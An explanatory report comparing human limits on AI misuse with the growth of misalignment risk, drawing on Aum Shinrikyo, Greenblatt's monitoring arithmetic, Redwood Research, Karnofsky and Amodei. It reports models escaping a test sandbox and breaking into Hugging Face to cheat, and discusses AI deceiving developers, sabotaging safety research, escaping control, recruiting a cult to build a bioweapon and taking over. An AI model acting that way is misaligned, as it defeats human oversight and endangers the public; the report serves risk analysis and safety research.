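# Human limits on AI misuse compared with the growth of misalignment risk

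## What is being compared, and the four human limits

An artificial intelligence (AI) system can cause harm through misuse, when a person deliberately uses it to do harm, or through misalignment, when it pursues aims its developers and users did not intend and would reject. Some researchers argue that harm from misuse has an upper limit, unlike harm from misaligned AI. A human attacker needs skill, helpers, time and physical access, and a better AI does not supply all of these. On this view, harm from a misaligned AI grows as the system becomes more capable and people leave it to work alone for longer. Others reply that AI is removing these limits on human attackers.

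This division is fairly standard. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review with contributions from more than 100 experts, groups the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) divides risks by cause: people who use AI as a tool for harm, AI systems that pursue the wrong goals, and effects such as mass unemployment that no single actor intends. The comparison here excludes those society-wide effects. It also excludes malfunctions that are plain mistakes, such as a chatbot getting a date wrong, because the system is not pursuing an aim that its makers would reject.

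One example of misuse, which Grey and Segerie include among notable AI incidents, is a fake video of the Ukrainian president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, surrendering to Russia. Whoever made it wanted to deceive viewers, and the software did what its user asked. A misalignment case from July 2026 opens *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, an article from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank in Washington. OpenAI disclosed that models in an internal test of hacking ability had escaped their isolated environment, reached the internet and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. By OpenAI's preliminary account, the models obtained information there that helped them cheat on the test. People at OpenAI had set the test, but none of them had asked the models to break into another company.

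Misuse and misalignment differ in whose aim the harm serves. According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), in misuse the user supplies the harmful objective, and the system need not depart from the user's wishes at all. A model can therefore be dangerous while obeying its user, and not every disobedient model is harmful. Misuse and misalignment can also occur together, for instance when a system given a criminal task goes further than the criminal wanted.

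An AI agent is an AI system that takes a series of actions with tools toward a goal, whereas an ordinary chatbot only answers questions. An agent's autonomy is how long and how far it works without a person stepping in. Bengio and colleagues reported in February 2026 that agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, up from under 10 minutes a year earlier. In May 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, found that the length of hacking tasks models complete alone was doubling every few months.

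Uplift is the gain in a person's chance of success from using AI, compared with the same person without it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* contains a schematic formula for what a person can do with assistance:

$$C_{\text{user,eff}} = f_{\text{amp}}(C_{\text{user}}, C_{\text{AI}}, X)$$

$C_{\text{user}}$ is what the person can do unaided, $C_{\text{AI}}$ is what the system can do, and $X$ covers the circumstances, such as the tools available and the restrictions on use. The formula does not specify the shape of $f_{\text{amp}}$, and most of the dispute about human limits is about that shape.

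Safeguards are the training, filters and monitoring that stop an AI system from helping with harm. Several companies added safeguards to models they released in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. Teaching a system to follow instructions faithfully does not prevent misuse, because the user is asking for harmful help.

### The four limits, and a cult that met all of them

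There are four human limits, which some writers call human bottlenecks. Each is a step in causing harm that needs a person, and so caps how much harm an attacker can do or how fast.

- **Skill** is what the people involved know how to do, including the practical knack that written instructions do not fully convey. Grey and Segerie cite an estimate that in 2022 about 30,000 people worldwide could follow even basic protocols for assembling a virus.
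- **Numbers** means how many people take part. Each extra participant adds labour, and each can also refuse or talk.
- **Attention** means hours of supervision. Grey and Segerie give the example of conventional drones, where one person can control only one aircraft and decides at human speed.
- **Physical reach** covers hands, materials and places. An AI system may explain uranium enrichment, CSIS notes, without supplying centrifuges or fissile material.

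The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo ran into all four limits in the 1990s, without AI. Shoko Asahara founded it in Tokyo in the mid-1980s as a yoga studio. After the cult spent millions of dollars on Japan's 1990 parliamentary election and won very few votes, his aim changed from surviving a coming apocalypse to starting one. Its members released the nerve agent sarin in the city of Matsumoto in 1994 and in the Tokyo subway in 1995. The two attacks killed 20 people and made thousands ill, according to *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011), a news report on the website of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank. The cult also tried repeatedly to attack people with botulinum toxin and anthrax, but those attempts appear to have hurt nobody.

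Most of what outsiders know about the biological programme comes from *Aum Shinrikyo* (Danzig, Sageman and colleagues, second edition 2012), a CNAS report first published in 2011. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy Secretary, and his team interviewed former and imprisoned members, some of them on death row. Bleek summarises the findings in *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* and discloses that he worked on the early stages of the research. The two accounts therefore rest largely on the same interviews, and their agreement is not independent confirmation.

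The cult had about 10,000 members in Japan by 1995, but very few of them could be told what was going on. Roughly a dozen members of the inner circle personally carried out the killings and the releases, and their small number limited the programme. Ordinary members staffed the production sites, probably often without knowing what they were making. Early in 1989 the cult had killed a disillusioned member who tried to leave, which gives some idea of how far it went to keep its secrets.

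The members had less skill than their degrees suggested. The head of the biological programme had studied agricultural and veterinary medicine and then done doctoral work in virology, and another senior member was a medical doctor. But both agents that the cult seriously pursued come from bacteria, and the programme head lacked the hands-on experience needed to grow them. "You need to have a hands-on feel for growing bacteria in a lab," Danzig said when the study came out.

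Aum controlled about two dozen properties in Japan and was willing to spend millions of dollars on unconventional weapons. Danzig and colleagues estimate that it produced some 450 metric tons of a liquid that was supposed to contain botulinum toxin. The liquid had no effect on mice, and a member who fell into a tank of it and nearly drowned showed no signs of illness. In 1990 the cult sprayed it anyway, from trucks, near two US naval bases, Narita airport, the Japanese parliament and the Imperial Palace. A pump that members later used for anthrax "spouted like a whale", one of them recalled. Aum had plenty of land, vehicles and tanks but still fell short on physical reach, because the material in the tanks was harmless and the spraying equipment was bad.

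The cult sprayed it after the mice had come to no harm, which points to the limit of attention. The leaders did much of the daily work themselves, even driving the trucks, and they exaggerated their projects' progress to please Asahara, so nobody was in a position to check. When three leaders were arrested in 1990 over a land purchase, the others expected a raid and dismantled the weapons facilities. Work began again in 1992, apparently on Asahara's whim. Nehorayoff, Ash and Smith (2016), who studied the cult's nuclear and chemical projects, blame unchecked fantasy, self-imposed ideological constraints and capricious leadership. Including these causes stretches "attention" beyond a count of supervised hours, but the effect was similar in that a rich organisation could not keep competent people on one problem for long enough.

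Aum's chemical weapons are a useful comparison with its biological ones because the cult, its leader and its money were the same. Danzig explains that a trained chemist can follow a recipe, and the study found that the equipment and materials were readily available on the open market. Skill and physical reach therefore limited the cult less, and its chemical weapons killed people. Limits differ between weapons, and an attacker blocked on one may turn to another. Aum pursued chemical weapons alongside biological ones and eventually in their place. Asahara reportedly concluded that American warnings about bioterrorism were a trick to make groups like his waste their time.

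Rosenau (2001), in *Aum Shinrikyo's Biological Weapons Program*, took the cult's failure, despite its resources, dedicated staff and high motivation, as a sign that biological weapons are far harder to make than many had alleged. Bleek thinks that several further obstacles would have stopped the cult even if it had overcome the ones that did. But he also thinks that it failed as much through bungling as through the inherent difficulty of the task, and that a later group may be less inept. He knows of only one other non-state attempt of the kind, the anthrax letters mailed in the United States in 2001. Aum's failure is good evidence that the four limits can constrain a wealthy group, but poor evidence of how much they would constrain a well-run one.

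### What "bounded" means

Misuse is bounded if its harm stops rising at some point as AI improves. The harm may still be large. Suppose that each drone needs its own pilot and carries a warhead of fixed size. An army with 10,000 pilots can then fly at most 10,000 drones at once, however good the software is, but that is enough to wreck a city. Now suppose that the software improves until one pilot can direct a hundred drones. The army's striking power is still limited, but the limit has risen to a million drones, if it can build that many.

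This report compares how the potential harm from human misuse and from misaligned AI changes as AI improves. If a human attacker's training, accomplices, hours and premises stay the same, does the harm they can do keep rising as the AI gets better, or does it level off because people must still carry out some of the steps? The same question applies to a misaligned AI as it becomes more capable and autonomous. It may be able to act without waiting for people, or it may turn out to need them too.

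"Misuse is bounded" contains two claims. The first is that human limits cap misuse of today's AI systems, and the second is that they will continue to do so as AI improves. A person can accept the first and reject the second, and evidence for one is often not evidence for the other. For example, an experiment in which AI-assisted beginners fail at a laboratory task supports only the first claim.

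The second claim also has to hold against very capable systems. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, adopts as a working assumption that AI will keep improving after it matches the most capable humans. If so, AI will not stay less skilled than experts, and a lasting cap on misuse has to depend on steps where the system's skill doesn't matter, such as getting hold of a controlled material or finding an accomplice who will not go to the police.

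Even if there is a cap on the harm each attacker can do, total harm rises if AI brings many more people up to that cap. CSIS counts a capability as significantly dangerous when it substantially increases speed, scale, reliability or concealment, and also when it expands who can achieve the harmful outcome.

### What the evidence can settle

Several kinds of evidence bear on these claims. An argument can show which premises a conclusion needs without showing that they are true. A calculation can start from an assumption, such as that people still do a tenth of the work in an attack, and derive an upper limit on speed or scale, but that limit is only as reliable as the assumption.

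Controlled experiments measure uplift directly by giving one group AI and another group only ordinary tools. But each experiment covers one model at one date, and its subjects are volunteers rather than determined attackers. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish test settings from real deployment, so tests of the AI systems themselves could miss dangerous abilities.

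Case reports, including Aum's, show that something happened outside the laboratory, and detailed ones show who did which part of the work. They cannot show how often it happens, because nobody counts undetected or abandoned attacks. Bengio and colleagues find many documented cases of AI-generated scams, fraud and blackmail, but little systematic data on how common or severe they are. Classifying the cases also takes care. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of 1,901 AI incidents, has coders judge the use that led to the harm, regardless of whether the system worked, so deliberately using a flawless system to cause harm counts as misuse. Coders must mark a case as unclear if the material does not show how people used the system.

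Trends, such as the growing length of the tasks that agents complete alone, are the most direct evidence of whether the limits will last. But using them requires extrapolation, and a trend in software tasks may be a poor guide to manual work.

CSIS offers a checklist for judging any of this. It pictures a harmful outcome as a gate and an attacker's resources and expertise as a ladder toward it. AI adds some rungs and leaves others missing. An evaluation, on this account, should establish:

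1. which harmful outcome is at issue, and the threshold for reaching it;
2. who the actor is, and what that actor already has;
3. which bottleneck the AI model removes or weakens;
4. how speed, scale, reliability, concealment or required expertise change as a result;
5. which human interventions and physical constraints remain;
6. whether the same capability also helps defenders.

Most benchmarks test only whether a model can perform a given task, which addresses the third point at best. The argument about human limits depends on the fifth. Perfect written instructions would have removed one bottleneck for Aum's biologists, who would still have needed practice at the bench, working equipment and a leader to whom they could bring bad news.

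## The argument that misuse is limited by people and misalignment is not

Several writers have each made part of the argument that human limits constrain misuse but not misaligned AI. The combined argument has five premises.

1. Misuse needs a person who wants to cause harm.
2. That person and any helpers must supply every step that the AI system cannot or will not carry out.
3. People who want to cause mass harm are few, and skill, numbers, attention and physical reach limit the few there are.
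4. A misaligned AI supplies the aim itself. It also supplies the agency, meaning the capacity to make a plan, notice that it is failing and change it without being told.
5. A misaligned AI's opportunities grow as systems become more capable and as companies and governments give them more to do.

On this argument, better AI increases the harm from misuse only until the steps people must carry out themselves become the limit, while the harm from misaligned AI keeps rising.

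### An exchange in December 2023

The clearest statement of the contrast is a comment under Aidan O'Gara's blog post *Adversarial Robustness Could Help Prevent Catastrophic Misuse* (11 December 2023). O'Gara wanted AI companies to work on adversarial robustness, a model's ability to keep refusing harmful requests when users try to trick it into answering. He was concerned that people would use AI for cyberattacks, political persuasion or biological weapons.

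Ryan Greenblatt, who researches how to control AI systems that may be misaligned, almost certainly wrote the comment. His first reply to O'Gara became *Managing catastrophic misuse without robust AI*, which the nonprofit Redwood Research published with a note naming "Ryan" as the main writer.

In that first reply Greenblatt argued that a company could contain misuse even if its models were easy to trick. He pictured the bioterrorist as a small team of non-experts who need many hours of advice, and so have to put hundreds or thousands of questions to the model. The company has to catch them only once to ban them and alert the police. Suppose that a plot takes 100 questions and that monitoring catches each one with a probability of only 5%. The chance of catching the plotters before they finish is

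$$1 - 0.95^{100} \approx 0.994$$

This depends heavily on there being few plotters. With 200 such teams, the same arithmetic gives a chance of about 70% that at least one gets all its answers. To address this, Greenblatt proposed that the company shut the service down or tighten its checks once more than three investigations were open. The formula also treats the chance of evading the monitors as independent for each question, although a user who has slipped past them once can probably do it again. Greenblatt accepted that his scheme would fail against someone who could do so consistently. His scheme also doesn't help with open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without a company watching.

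O'Gara answered that catastrophes are hard to cause, for people and AI alike. Attackers can use AI to find security holes, but defenders can use it to fix them. He also doubted the danger of AI persuasion, because people can ignore talk that does not help them, and printing, radio and television may each have changed persuasion more than chatbots will. If catastrophes are hard to cause, he wrote, people should worry less about both misuse and a rogue AI that suddenly wipes out humanity.

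Greenblatt agreed about sudden extinction, but he thought the difficulty of causing a catastrophe did much less to reduce the risk of an AI takeover. An AI that had escaped its developers' control could pursue a plainly harmful project for months. In his example, it earns money, founds a cult, and has the members build a laboratory and develop a biological weapon over about six months, using tens of thousands of queries to the AI. People misusing an AI would have to ask the right questions, make them look innocent enough to avoid detection, and solve whatever the AI could not, whereas an escaped AI could train its helpers and provide all the competence.

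He added that people could do less about an escaped AI once they noticed it. It might already have data centres nobody could find, and even shutting down the internet would be extremely costly and only postpone the problem. An AI could also take power without any sudden catastrophe, for instance by allying with a rogue state or running its own AI laboratory to build stronger successors. O'Gara accepted these points and said he had not been trying to assess all the risks.

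Aum Shinrikyo had the aim and the money to make biological weapons, but its leaders could not run a competent research programme. In Greenblatt's example, an escaped AI runs the research but still needs the cult. The example removes the need for people who share the harmful aim and know how to achieve it. Whether an AI could recruit the other workers and keep them working is a separate question. Greenblatt concluded only that an autonomous AI making such weapons was "perhaps more likely" than people doing it. His example was a thought experiment about future systems, and he offered no evidence that any system of 2023 could do these things.

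### How misalignment risk could rise with capability

Greenblatt's example starts with an AI that is already misaligned and free. Redwood Research's *Why do misalignment risks increase as AIs get more capable?*, an undated article by a single researcher, discusses how likely such a situation is and describes three mechanisms by which it should become more likely.

The chance of "egregious" misalignment may itself rise. The author uses this term for a system that strategically deceives its developers and works against them, without their detecting it or training it out. A system can do this more easily if much of its reasoning happens in internal computations that people cannot read. The author expects, but is not certain, that such opaque reasoning will increase with capability. Developers may also come to rely more on long-horizon reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial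 and error on lengthy tasks, and the author thinks this makes misalignment more likely.

As AI systems become more capable, people will also use them more and let them do more. When the article appeared, AI systems mostly had narrow permissions and people checked their work, especially where a mistake would be expensive. The author expects companies to run powerful systems autonomously and on a massive scale because doing so will be very productive. A misaligned system would then have more chances to do damage.

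A more capable system would also do more harm with each chance. Inside a company, it could quietly weaken computer security or sabotage safety research. It would also have a better chance of escaping control. The author stresses that an escaped system would still be far from taking over the world, because it would have to out-compete humanity, which would be hard even if its developer had been as careless as possible.

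These mechanisms compound. Suppose a new model is twice as likely as the last to be misaligned, gets twice as many opportunities and succeeds twice as often when it tries. The risk is then about eight times as high, as long as the probabilities are small and the three changes are independent. The first factor has no equivalent for human misuse, since a better AI does not make its users more malicious. The other two also increase misuse risk, because misusers can exploit the system's wider permissions and greater skill if it obeys them.

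The author also guesses the total risk in units of AI takeover, where a risk of 1% means that a person would accept a 1% chance of takeover to eliminate it. The guess is 0.25% for AI systems that make AI research and development three times as fast, 5% for systems that make it ten times as fast, and 25% for systems only just able to automate the research completely. Between the first two stages, the guessed risk grows twentyfold while the speed-up grows a little more than threefold.

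All three figures describe risks that are "basically unmitigated", meaning that the company makes no special effort against hidden misalignment but still takes measures that are useful for other reasons. They are one researcher's judgements, not measurements or model outputs. The author calls them very uncertain and says they depend on properties of systems that nobody had yet built. For example, the author expects substantially lower risk if people can still read the systems' reasoning.

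The article has no matching series for misuse. The three guesses therefore support the claim that misalignment risk rises steeply, at least in one informed person's view, but they don't show whether misuse risk rises more slowly. A risk measured in units of takeover cannot exceed 100%, so calling misalignment "unbounded" means only that nothing comparable to the four human limits would stop the risk well short of that.

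### Several hundred million copies

Misaligned AI most obviously escapes the limit on the number of people, because a developer can copy software. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, estimated how many copies there could be. He deliberately did not assume superhuman intelligence, only a system that can do whatever a person working remotely from a computer can do.

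The inputs come from Ajeya Cotra's "biological anchors" report, which estimates how much computing power such a system would need. Karnofsky assumed that it would arrive fairly early, around 2036, that training it would take about $10^{30}$ arithmetic operations, and that running one copy would take about $10^{14}$ operations per second. The computing power used for training could then pay for

$$\frac{10^{30}\ \text{operations}}{10^{14}\ \text{operations per second}} = 10^{16}\ \text{seconds}$$

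of running time. A year has about $3.2 \times 10^{7}$ seconds, so this comes to roughly 300 million years, or 300 million copies running for one year each. Karnofsky compares that with the US armed forces, including reserves, which are less than a hundredth of the size. It is about 6% of the world's working-age population. The copies could also earn money to rent more hardware, or find ways to run more cheaply on the hardware they have, and he thinks their number could quickly reach billions.

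The count scales directly with its inputs. Karnofsky's figure for the computing power needed to run each copy is about a tenth of the report's central estimate. With the central estimate and the same training figure, the count falls to about 30 million, still more than ten times the size of the US armed forces. He says using the report's central assumptions throughout would strengthen his point but push the date back.

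Some readers objected that a developer might spend its whole budget on training and have nothing left to run the copies. Karnofsky replied that a developer that had raised the money for a speculative project could probably raise as much again once it succeeded, and that computing would keep getting cheaper. This seems right for a system with obvious commercial value, but it doesn't settle how quickly the copies would appear.

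The calculation shows that software can escape the limit on numbers, but not that only misaligned software can. Three hundred million obedient copies would serve a dictator just as well, if the dictator controlled the computing power to run them. A small terrorist group would get only as many copies as it could pay for or steal, which would be far fewer. A misaligned AI might not need to buy or steal any, because its developer and paying customers would already be running it in large numbers. This seems to me the real difference between misuse and misalignment in Karnofsky's numbers, and it disappears for any attacker with as much computing power as an AI company.

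### Which premises depend on evidence, dates or assumptions

Misuse by definition requires someone who wants harm, and almost by definition that person must supply whatever the AI cannot. Both statements hold for any AI at any date, but neither sets a limit on misuse. The limit depends on how much the AI cannot do, and that changes. In 2023, Greenblatt was thinking of a chatbot that advises people who then do the work. An agent that does the work itself leaves less for its operator to supply, which is the core of the reply that AI removes the limits on attackers too.

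Whether dangerous people are few and limited is an empirical question, and the answer varies with the harm. For mass killing, the historical record gives the claim some support. In the same discussion, Greenblatt doubted that AI assistance would make an attack with more than 100 million deaths much more likely, partly because few reasonably competent people want to kill as many others as possible. He also acknowledged that many people who knew more than he did considered the danger large. The historical record leaves out people who would have attempted mass killing if it had been easier.

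The claim that misusers are few and weak fits small groups bent on mass death much better than it fits criminals or states. It fails for theft. Redwood Research points out that thousands or tens of thousands of people already hack for pay, so AI adds to cybercrime mainly by making that labour cheaper. Governments are another exception because they have trained staff, money and lawful premises. O'Gara's own list of worries that remain if catastrophes are hard to cause includes arms races and authoritarian regimes that nobody can remove.

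The premise about aim and agency assumes that a misaligned AI exists and describes what it would have. Karnofsky explicitly asks his readers to suppose that, for whatever reason, AI systems coordinate to overthrow humanity, and leaves the reasons for other essays. When a reader asked why separate systems should cooperate, he said there was no clear answer, but that systems built by very similar processes might well share goals.

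Researchers can test how long an agent works without help and how often it recovers from a mistake. Testing for a hidden aim is much harder, because a system with one has a reason to behave well during the test. The Hugging Face break-in shows that models can take harmful steps nobody requested, but cheating on a test is not nearly enough to show a lasting plan to gain power.

Misuse already happens, so its harm needs no discount for the possibility that it never will. A fair comparison has to multiply the harm from a powerful misaligned AI by the chance that such a system comes to exist and gets free. If that chance were one in a thousand, the harm would have to be a thousand times as large as the harm from misuse to count equally. Redwood Research's guesses account for this chance, but Karnofsky's count of copies indicates only how bad things could get, not how likely they are.

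The claim that a misaligned system's opportunities will grow is partly a forecast about what people will choose. Companies have a commercial reason to widen an AI agent's permissions and check its work less often, but they could decline to. If they kept a person involved in every important decision, the system's opportunities would grow much more slowly than its abilities. Human involvement would then limit the risk from misalignment, but only for as long as companies accepted the delay.

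Some researchers doubt that the two categories are worth separating. In his talk *Reframing AGI Threat Models*, Richard Ngo argues that misuse and misalignment may lead to many of the same threats, and that the technical work overlaps because developers have to monitor behaviour in both cases. Redwood Research expects the solutions to stay mostly separate, though it thinks monitoring against misuse also teaches developers something about controlling misaligned systems. The disagreement mainly affects how to organise research. The distinction still matters for forecasting harm, because a shortage of malicious experts slows a human plot but not an AI that has its own expertise.

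### The view that AI has no aims of its own

Anyone who regards AI purely as a tool will reject the argument's fourth premise. On this view, AI has no aims, so every danger must come from the people who build or use it, and human limits cap all the harm.

Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, found a closely related view among guests on the Lex Fridman podcast, an interview show that has hosted many AI researchers. They used several language models to extract the guests' arguments about AI risk from 493 episodes, released between April 2018 and March 2026, and to compare the optimists' premises with the pessimists'. Two human reviewers checked 200 of the extracted arguments and had no reservations about 196 of them. Koçak and colleagues summarise the dispute over existential risk as design against emergence. Six optimistic arguments held that because people design AI,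 it lacks the drives that evolution gave to living things and so has no motive for existential harm. Ten other optimistic arguments held that there is no credible near-term path to superintelligence. Fourteen pessimistic arguments held that a misaligned superintelligence would pursue goals with no place for humans.

Two of the guests, Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy, disagree about whether people can control AI. LeCun, a pioneer of modern neural networks, thinks people can manage the risks through gradual development and countermeasures. He expects everyone to have a personal AI assistant that works like a spam filter and is at least as smart as any AI that tries to manipulate them. Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who studies AI safety, compares permanent control of superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine. He argues that it would require extremely complex software to run without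 a single bug for a hundred years or more, and that an existential failure allows no second attempt. According to Koçak and colleagues, both men regard human extinction as unacceptable and agree about the current state of the technology, but they disagree about whether capability will arrive slowly enough for safety work to keep up and whether people could recover from a failure.

LeCun's spam filter analogy applies to a human attacker's AI as much as to a rogue one. If he is right, both risks shrink, and the difference between them matters less. Only the argument that AI lacks drives would, if correct, rule out misalignment but not misuse.

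One weakness of that argument is that a system can cause harm nobody wanted without anything like a survival instinct. It needs a goal and a harmful way of reaching it, as in the Hugging Face case, where the goal was to do well on a test. Someone who holds the tool view can answer that OpenAI's staff chose the test and built the isolated environment that failed, so the episode was an engineering mistake. Both descriptions fit the facts but lead to different expectations. If such episodes are ordinary engineering mistakes, they should become rarer as developers learn from them. If unintended aims emerge from training, the episodes may persist and grow more elaborate as the systems improve.

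In the podcast's disagreements about existential risk, about two-thirds of the underlying differences were over forecasts and beliefs about cause and effect, and only about a fifth were over present facts. One interviewer's guests are not a representative sample of experts, and language models classified the differences. Still, the pattern fits the argument about human limits, where both sides can accept every documented case of misuse and still disagree about what goals more capable systems will have and what they will be able to do alone.

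## The reply that AI removes the same limits for human attackers

Better AI helps human attackers too. A system that gives expert advice, does the work of a team and runs for weeks without supervision would weaken their limits of skill, numbers and attention all at once. People who make this reply mostly agree that a misaligned AI would be dangerous, but they reject the claim that misuse will level off.

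### Motive without ability

Bill Joy, then chief scientist at the computer company Sun Microsystems, made an early version of the argument in *Why the future doesn't need us* (2000), a *Wired* article about genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics. He wrote that nuclear weapons had required rare raw materials and secret information, and that biological and chemical weapons had tended to require large operations. The new technologies would require only knowledge, which put them within reach of individuals and small groups. Unlike a bomb, which explodes once, their products could also copy themselves, so the damage could keep growing after the attacker had stopped.

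Joy was thinking of Theodore Kaczynski, the mathematician known as the Unabomber, whose bombs killed three people over 17 years and gravely injured one of Joy's friends. "We're lucky Kaczynski was a mathematician, not a molecular biologist," Joy wrote.

Joy's forecasts have a mixed record. He thought a breakthrough to molecular assemblers, machines that build things by manipulating matter at the atomic scale, was quite likely within 20 years, but it did not happen. Knowledge alone had also not been enough for Aum Shinrikyo's biologists.

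In *The Adolescence of Technology*, a January 2026 essay, Dario Amodei revives Joy's argument and adds that AI could supply the practical skill attackers lack. Amodei runs Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, so he is describing a danger of products like his own. His concern is "powerful AI", which he defines as a system that is smarter than a Nobel prizewinner in most fields, can do whatever a person can do through a computer, and can work alone on a task for weeks. He thinks it could be only one or two years away, or much further. In *On The Adolescence of Technology*, a response to the essay, the blogger thezvi puts the chance of such a system by the end of 2027 below 10%, although he thinks it would be more dangerous than Amodei says.

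Mass killing takes both motive and ability, and Amodei suspects the two are negatively correlated. Someone who could release a plague today is probably a resourceful molecular biologist with a doctorate, a promising career and a lot to lose. Such a person rarely wants to kill strangers, and a "disturbed loner" with that motive usually lacks the skill and discipline. Amodei acknowledges exceptions, including Kaczynski and Bruce Ivins, the biodefence researcher who seems to have been behind the anthrax letters of 2001.

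Powerful AI would break this correlation by giving the loner the virologist's ability. Amodei compares the help to technical support, with an expert talking a customer through a complicated repair and diagnosing problems at each step, except that it would last weeks or months. He writes that Anthropic's tests in mid-2025 already suggested that its models might double or triple the likelihood of success in several relevant areas.

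Many terrorists are relatively well educated, which seems to contradict Amodei's claim that ability and the desire to kill are negatively correlated. He answers that people who succeed at difficult attacks will be highly able, even if most people who want to kill are not. He points out that less able people do commit school shootings, which demand little ability. This answer is coherent, but it also means that the record of successful terrorism cannot confirm the correlation. His evidence for the correlation is a plausible description of a virologist and a few famous cases.

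Some arithmetic shows why the correlation matters. The expected number of successful attacks per year is

$$N \times w \times s$$

where $N$ is the number of people able to attempt an attack, $w$ is the share of them who seriously attempt one in a given year, and $s$ is the chance that an attempt succeeds. Take the estimate of 30,000 people with basic virus-assembly skills as a rough value for $N$ without AI, and suppose that one in ten million of them tries each year. There would be one attempt about every 330 years. If AI raised $N$ to 30 million and nothing else changed, there would be three attempts a year. If the newly able people were also ten times as willing as the experts, there would be 30. With one attempt in 50 succeeding, the chance of at least one success within five years would then be about 95%.

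The 30,000 comes from a published estimate, and the other figures are invented. Together they illustrate how the danger can rise a great deal without anyone becoming more malicious, because AI helps people who were already malicious.

### One person and a team of agents

Like Karnofsky, Amodei expects that a developer could run a vast number of copies of a powerful AI. He estimates millions, each working at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed, either separately or together. An attacker who rented even a few would have the labour of a team without recruiting anyone who might refuse or reveal the plan. A secretive group like Aum could therefore grow its workforce without adding accomplices.

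However, the agents' provider can monitor them, and Greenblatt's scheme for catching plotters depended on this. Since mid-2025 Anthropic has run classifiers, separate programs that detect and block output related to biological weapons. Amodei says that in some models they account for close to 5% of the total cost of answering users. When he wrote, nothing required companies to keep such classifiers, and he feared that rivals would drop them to save money. The risk of betrayal therefore remains, but it now depends on an AI company's decisions and on whether the attacker can use an open-weight model instead.

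The same agents would reduce an attacker's supervision to setting a task, answering occasional questions and looking at the result. Competent agents could have checked Aum's programme for its overstretched leaders, but the cult went ahead despite the failed test on mice. Agents would give such a group more good staff, but its leaders could still ignore bad news unless they handed the decisions to the agents as well.

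### What governments gain

A shortage of people has hardly limited governments in building weapons, but it has limited their surveillance. If 100 million adults each talked for an hour a day within range of a microphone, listening to all of it would take 12.5 million people working eight-hour shifts, not counting analysis. Amodei notes that the US government could probably record all public conversations without violating the constitution, and that the volume of such recordings used to make them hard to use. AI could transcribe them, connect them and build a picture of many citizens' loyalties. He thinks it might even become possible to list everyone who disagrees with the government, including people who have never said so openly.

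Amodei worries about different actors for different harms. Weak actors can cause destruction wherever attack is much easier than defence, so the main danger there comes from the most numerous attackers, who are likely to be individuals and small groups. Seizing power requires overcoming everyone else, so that danger comes from actors who are already strong or closest to the technology. He is probably "substantially more" worried about the seizure of power. Governments also have reasons not to want some kinds of destruction. Amodei is generally sceptical of international cooperation on AI, but he thinks a ban on AI help with biological weapons has some chance because even dictatorships do not want massive bioterrorist attacks.

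He ranks the Chinese Communist Party as the greatest danger, because it combines advanced AI, autocratic government and an existing surveillance state. Democracies with advanced AI come next, then undemocratic countries that host large data centres, and then AI companies. Companies control the models and reach many millions of users, but they lack a state's legitimacy and infrastructure. The blogger calls it "curious" that a company's chief executive places companies fourth. He says the advantage will go to whoever has capital and the most capable AI willing to cooperate.

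### Rulers who need fewer people to obey

A coup or a campaign of repression needs soldiers, police and officials to carry it out. Any of them can refuse, delay or warn the victims, which makes large operations vulnerable. Amodei argues that what people are willing to do when given orders limits how repressive today's autocracies can be. AI systems that follow orders would remove this limit. His main fear about autonomous weapons is that there will be too few "fingers on the button", so that one person or a small group could operate an army of drones without anyone else's cooperation.

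Democracies are vulnerable to this as well. In the United States, the Fourth Amendment restricts government searches, and the Posse Comitatus Act restricts the use of the army for law enforcement. Amodei fears that a small group could get around such safeguards because AI tools need so few operators. If a president gave 10,000 soldiers an illegal order, thousands of people would have to break the law to carry it out, whereas a few technicians might be enough to do it with drones.

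The blogger also argues that a state would no longer need its citizens to produce goods, come up with ideas or fight, so the historical reasons for democracy's success might disappear. Kaczynski had reached a similar conclusion in a passage that Joy quotes, in which a tiny elite controls the machines and no longer needs anyone else's work. Joy thought Kaczynski's actions were criminally insane but saw some merit in the reasoning.

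Amodei considers two objections to his fears about conquest and repression. One is that nuclear weapons would deter a state with AI-run armies. He replies that powerful AI might find ways to locate submarines, disrupt the satellites that detect launches or influence the people who operate the weapons, though he says this may prove infeasible. The other is that defenders would have their own drones and cyberdefences. He accepts this only for defenders whose AI is comparably powerful, and worries that the leading country could use its AI to build better AI and pull further ahead.

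These replies about conquest are speculation about what a future system might discover. The argument about repression at home requires much less speculation, because a government could repress its citizens without defeating a rival power. Its citizens would have no comparable AI, and a balance between powerful states would not help them. The world might even settle into several AI-enabled autocracies, none able to overthrow the others.

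For now, rulers still need people. Amodei says that the drones in Ukraine are mostly not fully autonomous, and a drone army would need factories, electricity and repairs. Developers could train AI systems to refuse illegal orders, which would restore some of the restraint that reluctant soldiers provide. But a government that controlled the training could remove those refusals. Replacing soldiers with AI would also leave fewer people able to stop the AI if it had aims of its own, so a human-led coup of this kind could make an AI takeover easier.

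### Patience

Amodei's "best objection" to his own argument about lone attackers is that people may not use the ability that AI gives them. Many would-be mass killers are disturbed and unpredictable, and a biological attack may not appeal to them. It could infect the attacker, it is hard to aim at particular people, and it does not fit the military fantasies that many violent people have. It could also take months of guided work, and most of them lack the patience for that. Amodei adds that killers seem to copy one another's methods. Serial killing was common in the 1970s and 1980s, and mass shootings became more common in later decades, although he sees no change in technology that would explain the shift.

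Amodei calls this "very flimsy protection". Motives can change, and if killers follow fashions, biological attacks could become fashionable. Ideological terrorists can be patient, as the 11 September hijackers were. Attackers have already used chatbots, though not for biological attacks. Even if very few people have the motive, only one has to succeed. Amodei would still bet against an attack happening as soon as many people become able to carry one out, but he expects the risk to add up over several years and across millions of potential attackers.

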